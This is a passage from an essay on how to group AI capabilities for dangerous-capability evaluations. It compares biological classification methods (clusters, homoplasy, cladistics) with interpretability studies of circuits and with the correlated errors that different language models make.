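Boyd's idea of a homeostatic property cluster combines similarity and cause in a different way. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes such a cluster as a set of properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together. The cluster can have fuzzy edges. Biologists use "homeostatic" to describe the way a body keeps its temperature steady. The standard example of a cluster is a species, whose members resemble each other in anatomy, genes and behaviour because they interbreed, share ancestors and have adapted to the same way of life. No single property is essential, and hybrids can be borderline cases.

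Similarity suggests which things might form a group, and the cause of the similarity gives a reason to expect the group to last. Common descent is only one possible cause.

Reynolds applies this to general intelligence in AI, in response to a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to test a system once in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and speed, and give each area 10% of the total score. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing new memories would get nine points for speed, although it can't build on anything it learns. Reynolds objects to the equal weights, and also to testing only once, because a single score can't show whether a system will keep an ability after a delay or the loss of a tool.

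Intelligence, on this account, is a set of abilities together with whatever keeps them going when conditions change. Reynolds proposes three measures of this stability, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Profile stability is how well a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives a disturbance, such as a week's delay, a missing tool or reworded questions. If *r* is the average correlation between the original scores and the disturbed ones, the measure is (1 + *r*)/2.
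- Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows after one, three and seven days, in fresh sessions without notes.
- Error decay is how steadily the system reduces its mistakes over about five attempts with feedback.

The overall index is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on another. A system that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets about 0.55, where an ordinary average would give 0.67.

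This is a proposal without experimental results, and the scale has a flaw. The formula turns a correlation of zero, which means that the new pattern is unrelated to the old one, into 0.5, but Reynolds describes 0.5 as only halfway to a random rearrangement. Profile stability also does not detect a uniform loss, because halving every score leaves the correlation at 1. Reynolds therefore adds a separate measure of how far the average falls.

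Reynolds makes predictions that could fail. One is that, of two systems with about the same total score, the more stable one will do better at long tasks in real use within six months. Reynolds says that if stability adds nothing to what the total score already predicts, the framework adds no predictive value.

To justify a group of dangerous capabilities on Boyd's account, a list's authors would have to show that the capabilities are correlated, identify a cause, and show that the cause matters. Suppose a "hacking" group contains finding software flaws, writing code that exploits them and composing deceptive emails, and the list's authors believe these skills occur together because the model was trained on programming text. They could train a second version of the model on much less of that text. If the scores for finding flaws fall from 80 to 50 and for exploiting them from 75 to 45, while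 the score for deceptive emails stays at 70, then the programming text supports the first two skills, and the authors would need another reason to include deceptive emails in the group.

The cause of a correlation may also lie outside the model. Reynolds points out that schooling helps to keep human abilities correlated across a population, but treats this as background because the paper evaluates one system at a time. The people who write a list of dangerous capabilities can't ignore such causes. If hacking and virology scores rise together only because large developers train for both, the group stops being sound once a specialized company releases a model. If the list recorded the cause next to the group, testers would know when to stop relying on it, which they couldn't learn from the correlation alone. For most capabilities, though, nobody yet knows the cause.

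Reynolds would score systems with weakened tools or few tools, which would be a mistake in safety testing. The method distinguishes tools that extend an ability from tools that substitute for a missing one. In an invented example of the first kind, a system's score for recalling facts falls from 80% to 70% when its database is damaged and to 65% when the database is removed. In an example of the second, a system's score falls from 80% to 45% when testers shrink the text it can consult and to 20% when they remove it. Under Reynolds's scoring, a system that scores 90% with its tools and 45% without them gets credit for 45%. This may be fair as a measure of intelligence, but an attacker will keep the tools, so the harm depends on the 90%. Testers could still weaken the tools to find out which abilities depend on the same support.

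### General and special purposes

The botanist John Gilmour thought taxonomists should stop looking for the one true relationship between organisms. *On the Impossibility of a Monistic Account* (Dupré, 1999) quotes him calling true relationship a "bogey" and saying there are many kinds of relationship, including ancestry, form and cell structure. He thought taxonomists who accepted this would gain "flexibility and adaptability".

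Gilmour thought some classifications were better than others. Sneath (1989), in *Predictivity in taxonomy and the probability of a tree*, credits him with the idea that a natural classification is a general-purpose one that supports many predictions. Sneath had used this standard against the cladists, and the pheneticists also built on it when they gave every character equal weight. A special-purpose classification serves one need. Mayr and Bock give the example of sorting organisms into edible and poisonous.

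Grouping mushrooms by genus supports more predictions in total, but grouping them by whether they are poisonous is more useful for cooking. A cook who knows only that a mushroom is poisonous knows what matters most for cooking, but little else about it. Someone who knows only that it belongs to the genus *Amanita* can expect gills and pale spores, but can't tell whether it is safe to eat, because the genus includes both the deadly death cap and species that people eat.

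Scholars who study how libraries organize knowledge still argue about this. In *Is an all-purpose classification possible?*, Gnoli (2025) argues against an influential school that holds that every classification reflects a particular purpose and that none is superior to the others. Mayr and Bock take a middle position. They judge ordering systems mainly by convenience, but think a scientific classification has to fit the main theory of its field, which in biology is evolution. AI research has no comparably settled theory of where capabilities come from, which makes Gilmour's flexibility more attractive there.

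### Working back from an attack

Developers' lists are special-purpose classifications, because they start from kinds of harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) explains how to get from a harm to a test. The evaluator first finds out which decision the test will inform, such as whether to release a model. The evaluator next describes who might misuse the model and how, then adds a target and a time frame. From this scenario, the evaluator works out which capabilities would make a critical difference and sets the level at which each becomes dangerous. The paper recommends that experts agree on that level while they design the test, so that they don't argue about it once the results are in.

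A capability is usually critical for one of three reasons: it removes a bottleneck, it handles the hardest part of the work, or it lets the attacker operate on a much larger scale. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a software developer who works for a power company or similar business and decides to attack it. They would test the ability to get from one computer to others on the company's network, because that is critical to the attack. General programming is not critical, because the developer can already program, and neither is finding out about the target from outside.

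For example, suppose a hoaxer wants to pass off a new poem as the lost work of a famous dead poet. The hoax has four steps, and all of them must succeed. The table gives invented chances of success for two hoaxers, a calligrapher and a poet.

| Step | Calligrapher | Poet |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem in the right style | 5% | 80% |
| Copy the handwriting | 90% | 10% |
| Find paper of the right age | 80% | 80% |
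| Invent a believable history for the manuscript | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 1.8% | 3.2% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the four steps' probabilities, which for the calligrapher is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.018, or 1.8%. An AI system that has an 80% chance of writing the poem successfully raises this to 28.8%, sixteen times as high. The same system doesn't help the poet. A system that raises only the last step from 50% to 80% makes either hoaxer 1.6 times as likely to succeed. An evaluator worried about calligraphers should therefore test imitation of style first, and one worried about poets should test whether AI can help with handwriting.

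The resulting groups have little to do with similarity or origin. Imitating a poet and inventing a manuscript's history go on the same list because one hoax needs both, whether or not models' scores on them are correlated. A capability can also leave or rejoin the list when the attacker changes. If Gekker and colleagues' attacker were an outsider, finding out about the target would probably become critical again.

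This approach makes the reason for each entry on the list clear, but the list's quality depends on the scenarios behind it. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators often can't define every threat in advance, and recommend that they revise the scenarios as they go. Attackers may also have several routes to the same harm. For example, if a hoaxer could sell the poem as a typescript, handwriting would no longer be a bottleneck for anyone.

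### Recording which skills depend on which

Someone who breaks an attack into steps may want to know what each step depends on. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, try to record such dependence for language models in general. Their taxonomy arranges 14 broad abilities, divided into 91 subskills, in three layers. The primitive layer contains perception, attention and memory. The constructed layer contains reasoning, emotion, two kinds of language ability, and theory of mind (working out what others think and want). The integrative layer contains six abilities, including planning, creativity and moral reasoning.

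They say that one ability supports another if doing the second typically draws on operations associated with the first. Moral reasoning builds on theory of mind, for example, because judging an action often requires knowing what the person intended. Appearing in the same task is not enough. They assigned abilities to layers using research on people, looking at which abilities develop early in childhood and which make use of others. They gave more weight to evidence that one ability uses another when it conflicted with the order of development.

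Support runs in one direction, unlike a correlation. If planning needs memory, a model with a poor memory should plan badly, but a good memory doesn't guarantee good planning. A tester could save work by running a simple test of the supporting skill first and skipping the more demanding test of the dependent skill if the model fails. Meta's practice of testing for cyber risk once a model reaches a certain standard of coding relies on much the same reasoning.

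However, a language model's advanced skills may not depend on the same basic skills as a person's. Fang and colleagues describe what they call ability inversion, in which a model does well on problems that people find advanced but fails at counting or simple symbol manipulation. If a model can do the advanced task without being reliable at the basic one, failing the basic test is a poor reason to skip the advanced test. Fang and colleagues therefore present the support relations as hypotheses about models, and suggest testing them by improving a lower-layer skill and checking whether the higher one improves too.

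Fang and colleagues have not run those experiments. They used language models to label 15,934 research papers by the abilities each one studied. Theory of mind was a main subject of 114 papers and social reasoning of 281. If the subjects were unrelated, about two papers (114 × 281 ÷ 15,934) would cover both, but 62 did, roughly 31 times as many. Researchers therefore tend to study the two together, perhaps because the abilities depend on each other or because the same people are interested in both. Fang and colleagues draw no conclusion about dependence from this overlap.

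The taxonomy has no separate heading for hacking or weapons. An evaluator would have to describe hacking as a combination of planning, reasoning and other abilities, and then find out whether models combine them that way.

### Why a purpose doesn't settle which tests to use

A list organized by harm needs neither a correlation nor a training record, so it seems to avoid the dispute, but it doesn't help evaluators find out whether a new model has an ability that they can't test directly. They are in the same position as a mushroom picker, who can't find out whether an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous by looking up the group "poisonous", because the picker has to know the answer before putting the mushroom in the group. In practice, pickers rely on what the mushroom looks like or what it is related to.

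Evaluators often can't test a dangerous capability directly. They won't build a weapon to see whether a model's instructions work, so they choose safer substitutes. Suppose an evaluator wants to prevent a literary hoax in which a model imitates a dead poet, and the available substitutes are a quiz on the poet's life and an exercise in imitating a living novelist. Among past models, skill at imitating the poet had a correlation of 0.9 with quiz scores and 0.7 with scores on the novelist exercise. An evaluator who groups by similarity would choose the quiz. One who groups by origin would choose the novelist exercise if imitating either writer uses the same mechanism, and would suspect that quiz scores correlated with imitation only because larger models both know more facts and write better. Knowing that the purpose is to prevent a hoax isn't enough to tell which evaluator is right.

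Gekker and colleagues run into this problem with a test of finding software flaws. If the flaw was in the model's training data, the model may recall a solution, and the test no longer measures whether it can discover flaws. If the model can search the internet, it may find a description of the flaw. Cutting off the internet prevents that but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online. So evaluators who start from a purpose still need to know something about the model's training before they can say what their test measures.

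Evaluators face a similar choice when they decide how finely to divide a capability. Gekker and colleagues note that finding software flaws could be one capability or several, one for each type of flaw. They recommend whichever definition makes testing efficient and suits the decision. But testing a single type of flaw is efficient only if success at finding that type predicts success at finding the others, and evaluators need evidence about similarity or origin to know whether it does.

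A defender of purpose-based lists could reply that evaluators should test the whole scenario instead of substitutes. Meta comes fairly close to this when it has a model attack a simulated corporate network. Where such a test is possible, it probably gives better evidence than any easier test that correlates with it. But one simulated network has to represent all the real ones, and for many harms a full simulation is too expensive or too dangerous.

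The purpose determines which mistakes matter most. Gekker and colleagues point out that missing a dangerous capability can lead to a risky release, while too strict a test can hold back a useful model and make people trust the tests less. If a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm, the evaluator of the hoax could order a full test whenever a model scores high on either the quiz or the novelist exercise. This requires more testing, and it misses any model that can imitate the poet but does badly on both.

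## Does similar behaviour show a common cause?

If abilities that look alike in tests usually had the same cause, grouping by similarity and grouping by origin would give nearly the same list, and an evaluator would rarely have to choose between the quiz and the novelist exercise. The more often similar results have separate causes, the more the two lists differ. Biologists use the term homoplasy for likeness that arises independently instead of by inheritance, and they have long measured how common it is in animals and plants. Researchers have started to investigate something comparable in language models by looking inside them.

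### How common homoplasy is in biology

The standard measure is the consistency index, which Kluge and Farris introduced in 1969. Hoyal Cuthill and Lloyd (2024), in *Measuring homoplasy I*, give it as

consistency index = m / s,

where m is the fewest changes that could produce the observed states of a trait and s is the number of changes the trait needs on a particular tree. Having or lacking wings needs at least one change. On a tree of living vertebrates it needs two, because birds and bats gained wings separately, so the index is 1/2 = 0.5. An index of 1 means no homoplasy.

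To calculate the index for a whole set of traits, biologists first add up the changes across all the traits. In the earlier example of the lizard, the crocodile and the bird, the ten traits require at least ten changes. The tree that joins the crocodile to the bird requires exactly ten, so its index is 10/10, or 1. The tree that joins the crocodile to the lizard requires thirteen, so its index is 10/13, or 0.77.

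That score is misleadingly high for the wrong tree, because seven of the ten traits changed in only one animal, and such traits fit any tree equally well. Without them, the index falls to 3/6 = 0.5. *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution* lists this sensitivity among the index's limitations, and adds that the index tends to indicate more homoplasy as a study includes more species and traits. Biologists therefore often also report the retention index, which is (g − s)/(g − m), where g is the most changes the traits could need on any tree. In this example, g is 13 if the frog is included as a fourth animal. The retention index is then 1 for the right tree and (13 − 13)/(13 − 10) = 0 for the wrong one.

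In *Quantifying the extent of morphological homoplasy*, Al Sayad and Yassin (2019) measured homoplasy, which is similarity not inherited from a common ancestor, across 490 traits in 56 species of fruit flies and their relatives. They drew the family tree from DNA, so the traits under study did not determine its shape. Two thirds of the changes on the tree were homoplastic, but homoplasy accounted for only about 13% of the similarities between pairs of species.

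Both figures can be true because a trait that no species ever lost involves no changes, but every pair of species shares it. When two of these flies share a trait, they usually both inherited it from a common ancestor, even though most changes in the group's history happened more than once.

Things that people make may fit a tree less closely. In *A molecular clock for writing systems*, Fukui (2026) scored 300 writing systems on 50 yes-or-no features and found a consistency index of 0.10, which implies about ten changes per feature where one would have been enough. Fukui attributes this to borrowing between scripts, though the large number of scripts would also lower the index. The retention index was 0.85, so similar scripts still tended to be close together on the tree. AI developers also borrow from one another through distillation and merging.

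Parsimony chooses the tree with the least homoplasy, even though homoplasy is common. Farris denied that this method assumes homoplasy is rare, and gave the example of ten traits that unite species A and B against one that unites B and C.

A little algebra shows how much homoplasy weakens the case for grouping A with B. Suppose each trait has the same probability p of being a homoplasy, independently of the others. The odds in favour of grouping A with B, and against grouping B with C, are

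p(1 − p¹⁰) / [p¹⁰(1 − p)].

The top line is the chance that the B–C trait is a homoplasy and at least one of the ten A–B traits is sound. The bottom line is the chance that all ten are homoplasies and the B–C trait is sound. If p is 0.5, the odds are 1,023 to 1. If p is 0.9, they are about 17 to 1, and as p approaches 1 they approach 10 to 1. Homoplasy makes the A–B grouping less certain but never makes it less likely than the B–C grouping.

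This works only if the traits are independent and each is equally likely to be a homoplasy, whichever grouping it supports. The second requirement fails in Felsenstein's model, because matches between two fast-changing lineages are especially likely to be homoplasies. Independence is a serious problem for AI. If two companies train their models for the same ten public tests, the models will match on all ten, and a tester who counted these as ten separate matches would be badly overconfident.

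### What a circuit is

Nobody appears to have calculated a consistency index for AI capabilities. It would be hard to do because the index needs a family tree, and some models have several parents. But researchers can examine the mechanism behind a behaviour directly, much as Wiley wanted biologists to examine the fine structure of fish spines before deciding that two species had inherited them.

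A language model has many layers, each containing attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and the MLP processes the information at each position. Later components can use the output of earlier ones, so a researcher can draw the model as a network of linked components. A circuit is a small part of this network that is enough to produce the model's behaviour on one task.

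Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain how to find which links inside a model matter for a behaviour. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The researcher runs the model on both phrases and records the signal along every link, then reruns the plural phrase with one link's signal replaced by the signal from the singular phrase. If the model's preference for "are" weakens, that link matters for choosing the verb.

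A model with 8 billion parameters has roughly a million links, so testing them one at a time would take too long. Researchers instead estimate all the effects together using gradients, average the estimates over hundreds of examples, and keep the links with the largest effects. To check the result, they replace the signals along every link outside the circuit and see how well the model still does. The measure is called faithfulness:

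faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score).

Suppose the score is the probability of a plural verb minus the probability of a singular one. If the full model scores 0.8, the fully corrupted model scores −0.8 and the circuit scores 0.56, the circuit recovers 1.36 of the 1.6-point gap between the two models, so its faithfulness is 0.85. Hanna and colleagues used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85.

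One common way to compare two circuits is to measure their overlap, which is the number of links they share divided by the number of distinct links across the two. Two circuits of 100 links each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. Another common way is to run one task's circuit on the other task and measure its faithfulness there.

### Whether similar tasks share a circuit

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. Five were "formal" tasks about getting language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word. The other five were "functional" tasks that use language for something else, such as keeping track of which object is in which box, or naming a year later than a given one. Some neuroscientists think the human brain has a language network separate from the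 regions that reason. If models were organized the same way, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and very little with those for functional tasks.

Circuits overlapped little, whether they were of the same kind or different kinds. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, and 0.11 both between two functional circuits and between a formal and a functional one. These figures are still well above chance, since two random circuits that each contained 2% of a model's links would overlap by only about 0.01. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are almost the same task. In the one model where the team also tested arithmetic, the arithmetic circuit did not overlap much with the circuit for choosing a later year, although both tasks are about numbers.

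Running each circuit on the other tasks gave a different result. The median faithfulness was 0.11 for a formal circuit on another formal task and 0.14 for a functional circuit on another functional task. For circuits run on tasks from the other group, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. None of these circuits does another task well, but when the team clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed a cluster separate from the functional ones. The same data therefore support or undermine a "grammar" group depending on the measure. Hanna and colleagues regard both measures as valid, but point out that running a circuit accounts for how much each link matters, while counting shared links does not.

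A model may use more than one mechanism even for a single task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four simple tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in three models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, then tested the circuits on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing if it did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

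| Task | Example | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling what is in a box | "The ring is in box A and the coin in box B. Box A contains the" | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | "20 + 30 =" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | "blue, seven, hat, blue, seven," | 9 | 0 | 0 |
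| All pairs of variants | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object, though a person would hardly regard these as separate skills.

Still, the 93 failures in 136 pairs are weaker evidence against a common mechanism than they appear. In most of them, a circuit transferred in one direction but not the other, as we would expect if the circuit for a harder variant contained the circuit for an easier one. In Llama, for example, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the other way round. Only the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are strong evidence of different mechanisms. Also, 101 of the 136 pairs come from one task, recalling what is in a box, so the totals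 mostly reflect results on that task.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed equal numbers of addition and box problems and looked for one circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the circuits found on each task separately. Yet the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the separate box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the links in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 2% to neither. Finding one faithful circuit for a collection of "hacking" examples would therefore not show that hacking is a single capability.

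### Whether different models use the same circuit

Comparing separately trained models is closer to the biologists' problem of birds and bats. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three small models that each use about a billion parameters at a time. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary models, while OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its 7 billion parameters for each word.

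Xu looked for groups of attention heads that behave alike, such as those that attend to the previous word, and disabled each group by replacing its output with an average. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, at choosing the right name. In the example above, the right name is Anna and the repeated name is Tom.

| Heads disabled | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
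| Heads that attend to the previous word | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Heads that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |

All three models can do the task, meaning they almost always give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. But a different group of attention heads matters most in each. If a developer removed the skill from Pythia by disabling the heads that attend to the previous word, the same change would slightly improve OLMo's performance.

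Xu tested three more tasks and concluded that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model depended mainly on the same kind of head to a comparable degree. That seems too strong, though the models do differ a good deal. On one of the tasks, remembering which person lives in which city, OLMo and OLMoE both depended mainly on heads that attend to the previous word. With these heads disabled, OLMo lost 32 points and OLMoE 38, which look comparable. On the name task, Pythia and OLMo also lost about the same amount without the heads that attend to the repeated name.

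Xu's results also show that similarity can be misleading in a model's internals as well as in its behaviour. On the city task, five attention heads in Pythia attended to the right city, as a working mechanism should, but they attended mainly to the start of the text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 86% when Xu disabled them, which shows that they had been interfering with the task.

Whether two models share a mechanism may depend on how finely one describes it. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on 58 concepts from the programming language Python and 57 from Rust. For a concept such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote many pieces of code that contained a loop but otherwise differed, and recorded which neurons were active in all of them. Wilam then removed the neurons that were also active when the word "for" appeared without its structural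 role, for instance in a comment. The share of neurons left shows how much of the model's activity is specific to the concept rather than the word.

Largely the same concepts had the most dedicated neurons in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but those neurons were in different parts of the network. The signal was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. For some simple Python keywords, the number of active neurons also rose sharply in Qwen's second and third layers, while DeepSeek had almost none until about the tenth.

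Wilam concludes that the two models represent the same concepts but process them in different places and in different ways. The languages themselves may partly explain why the concepts match. Wilam finds that a concept gets more dedicated neurons when its keyword is less ambiguous, and a keyword is equally ambiguous for both models. Dedicating neurons to the same concepts is also a much weaker similarity than using the same steps to write a program. With only two models, Wilam can't tell whether the differences come from the training data, the design or the random starting weights.

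### How much the circuit studies can support

These four studies cover small models and very simple tasks. Hanna and colleagues chose models of up to 8 billion parameters because, in 2025, their methods could not handle larger ones. Most of the tasks end with the model predicting a single word or number. Breaking into a network may take thousands of steps, and nobody knows whether a skill of that size has anything like a compact circuit.

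Low overlap between two circuits is also weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it looks. Rai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that a single model can have several circuits that support the same task but overlap little. If so, two researchers could find different circuits for one mechanism by using different methods. Overlap was also not very informative about transfer in Rai and colleagues' own results. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants whose circuits both transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

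Rai and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering examples according to which links mattered for each one. The clusters cleanly separated different tasks and mostly separated the seven pairs of variants with the clearest differences. For the other pairs, the results were not consistently better than dividing the examples at random. A developer who wanted to group dangerous capabilities by mechanism could not yet rely on this method except in obvious cases.

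The four studies show that one heading, or even one task, can cover several mechanisms. None of them checks whether tasks with similar circuits are also the tasks on which models' scores rise and fall together, and this is the biggest gap for choosing between the groupings. They also don't show how often a tester would be wrong to infer a shared mechanism from a high correlation between two sets of scores.

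### Models that make the same mistakes

The best evidence on the other side comes from wrong answers. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, but there are several ways to be wrong, so agreement on errors is stronger evidence of a common cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Among the 349 open models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

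The random baseline is generous to the idea of a common cause, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also agree on errors more often than chance. What matters more is which pairs agree most. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much several features of a pair raised its rate of agreement. The last row below adds up their separate estimates for the accuracy of the two models and for the combination:

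| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not included |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Among the open models on HuggingFace, sharing a company and an architecture raised agreement more than accuracy did. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the company. The analysis could not adjust for architecture on Helm because many of the models are proprietary and their architectures are secret, so similar designs could explain some of the apparent effect of accuracy. Still, the more accurate a pair of models was, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. Using a different measure, Goel and colleagues independently found in 2025 that mistakes are more similar among more capable models.

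A Google model called text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but an undisclosed common source seems much more likely than coincidence. Similar behaviour can therefore be very good evidence of a common origin when agreement is this close, though an average pair's 60% agreement is much weaker evidence.

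Models can agree on answers without reaching them in the same way. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. At each layer, a model represents a problem as a long list of numbers. Usama and Chang measured how similar the pattern formed by these lists across the problems was in different models, on a scale from 0 for no similarity to 1 for patterns identical apart from rotation and scale.

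Usama and Chang split each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in problems in similar ways but reason differently. However, the drop could simply reflect that later layers prepare the next word of the answer and models have different vocabularies. The high similarity before the split is also weak evidence of a common way of thinking, because models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864 in a comparison where trained models scored only 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore probably comes from the general design of language models.

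The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly, while questions about science or common sense can be answered correctly in more ways. They proposed this after seeing the results and say that it needs separate testing. If they are right, a high score would be better evidence of a particular mechanism for some capabilities than for others, and a tester would want to know how many workable methods each capability allows.

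### What convergence means for the two groupings

Suppose every strong model came to find software flaws by the same internal method because no other method works well. A tester could then infer the method from the score, and knowing which company trained the model or which base model it started from would add almost nothing. Grouping by similarity would give the same answer as grouping by mechanism and take far less work. Such convergence would make training history a less useful guide and similarity a more useful one, even though homoplasy (similarity that doesn't come from shared ancestry) is usually a reason to distrust similarity. The inference from similar behaviour to a common cause would still hold, because the demands of the task would be that cause.

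If models behave alike but work differently inside, testers can still use that similarity to predict results on tests much like those already run, but they have less reason to expect the models to agree on anything else. The evidence so far is closer to this case. Strong models from different companies increasingly make the same mistakes, but the few studies of models' internal workings have found a mixture of shared and different mechanisms.

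It is also unclear how much of the agreement is convergence. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023) points out that a trait can be widespread without being convergent. Many animals have hooves, but they inherited them from a common ancestor, so the number of hoofed species is little evidence of how useful hooves are. Sharks and dolphins, by contrast, evolved similar body shapes from very different starting points because both have to move quickly through water. To establish that a trait is convergent, one has to show that it arose separately several times.

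Language models with separate origins are hard to find. Two companies may start from different random weights and still train on much the same web pages, including the same errors, and some train on the outputs of each other's models. Their models are then closely related through training data, even though they don't descend from a common model. The agreement that Kim and colleagues found could therefore come from shared data, which would support grouping by training history. Comparing models trained on deliberately different data would help test this explanation.

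Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar think convergence is unusually predictive where it holds, but only for someone who knows what it depends on. Sharks and dolphins developed a similar shape, but both are vertebrates, and invertebrates in the same water did not develop that shape. A tester who expects a new model to resemble other strong models also relies on conditions that usually go unstated, such as broad training on human text. That expectation would be much less reliable for a model trained mainly on DNA sequences.

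## Which grouping lasts when models and tests change?

New models and tests arrive every month, so a grouping of dangerous capabilities stays useful only if it is stable. A grouping is stable if people get the same groups after adding or replacing the tests or the models (in biology, the characters or the species). Keeping the same headings isn't enough, because a company could keep "cybersecurity" on its list for ten years while changing what it covers every year.

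Developers need stable groups mainly because they set thresholds on group scores. Suppose a hacking group contains five tests, and a model scores 80 on three and 40 on the other two. Its average is 64, below the threshold of 70. If a new analysis moves the two low-scoring tests into a "planning" group, the model's hacking average rises to 80 and crosses the threshold, even though the model hasn't changed. Regrouping causes the same problem for anyone comparing this year's models with last year's.

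But a grouping can also be stable because nobody has re-examined it. The ornithologist Cracraft (1972) suspected that the accepted classification of birds reflected "conservatism of opinion rather than reality". He found the wish for stability understandable, but thought it had distracted systematists from working out how birds were related. A list of dangerous capabilities should likewise change when models gain a new kind of ability or when evidence shows that a group was wrong, but not merely because a tester swapped one good hacking test for another.

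### The biologists' test of stability

Pheneticists expected their classifications to be stable because they treated the traits they used as a sample from a larger population of traits. Cladists expected stability because all traits passed down the same family tree. Biologists could test both methods by using each to classify the same species twice, once from larvae and once from adults, or once from anatomy and once from proteins. The better method would be the one whose two classifications agreed more.

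In 1978 Mickevich published a comparison of this kind, using eight methods on nine data sets, and reported that the cladistic classifications agreed more. Rohlf and Sokal objected to the design in 1980, and Mickevich replied that year with some changes to the methods and new results. Colless criticized how Mickevich did the analysis. Rohlf, Colless and Hart reanalysed the data in *Taxonomic Congruence* (1983) and could not reproduce Mickevich's figures for agreement or confirm that cladistics had the advantage. Other cladists had meanwhile reported the same advantage in a group of bugs, but Sokal and Rohlf disputed that result too.

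Agreement between classifications is harder to score than it sounds, and Rohlf published a separate paper on the problem in 1982. One possible score is the number of groups that two classifications share, divided by the largest number they could share. A fully branching tree of five species contains three groups, not counting single species or the whole set. Suppose a method produces these groups:

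| Characters used | Groups |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | AB, ABC, DE |
| Proteins | AB, ABC, ABCD |

The two trees share two of a possible three groups, so the method scores 0.67. A more cautious method might find only the group AB from either set of characters and leave everything else unresolved. It would score 0.33, even though its two classifications are identical. If we instead divide by the number of groups the method found, the cautious method scores 1, higher than the first method. Which method ranks as more stable can therefore depend on how the score treats methods that find fewer groups.

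After this dispute, the claim that cladistic classifications are more stable had lost much of its support. The critics hadn't shown that phenetic ones are more stable, and they weren't neutral, since Sokal had helped to found phenetics. Ward and colleagues later argued for the stability of complete clades, but their argument concerns how to name groups once biologists have a tree. It doesn't show that different characters will give the same tree.

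Li and Lecointre (2009), in *Formalizing reliability in the taxonomic congruence approach*, proposed judging each group separately, by how often it reappears across independent data sets. Researchers more often pool all the data and measure how consistently a group reappears when the pool is resampled. Repetition across independent data sets is the more demanding test, because resampling can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole pool. Judging groups separately also suits a safety list, where a tester may want to know whether one group is reliable even if the rest of the list is not.

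### Why factor studies find different groups

Researchers have used factor analysis many times to group language models' abilities by similarity, with different tests and models. They did this without also grouping the same abilities by origin, so they have, in effect, run half of Mickevich's comparison.

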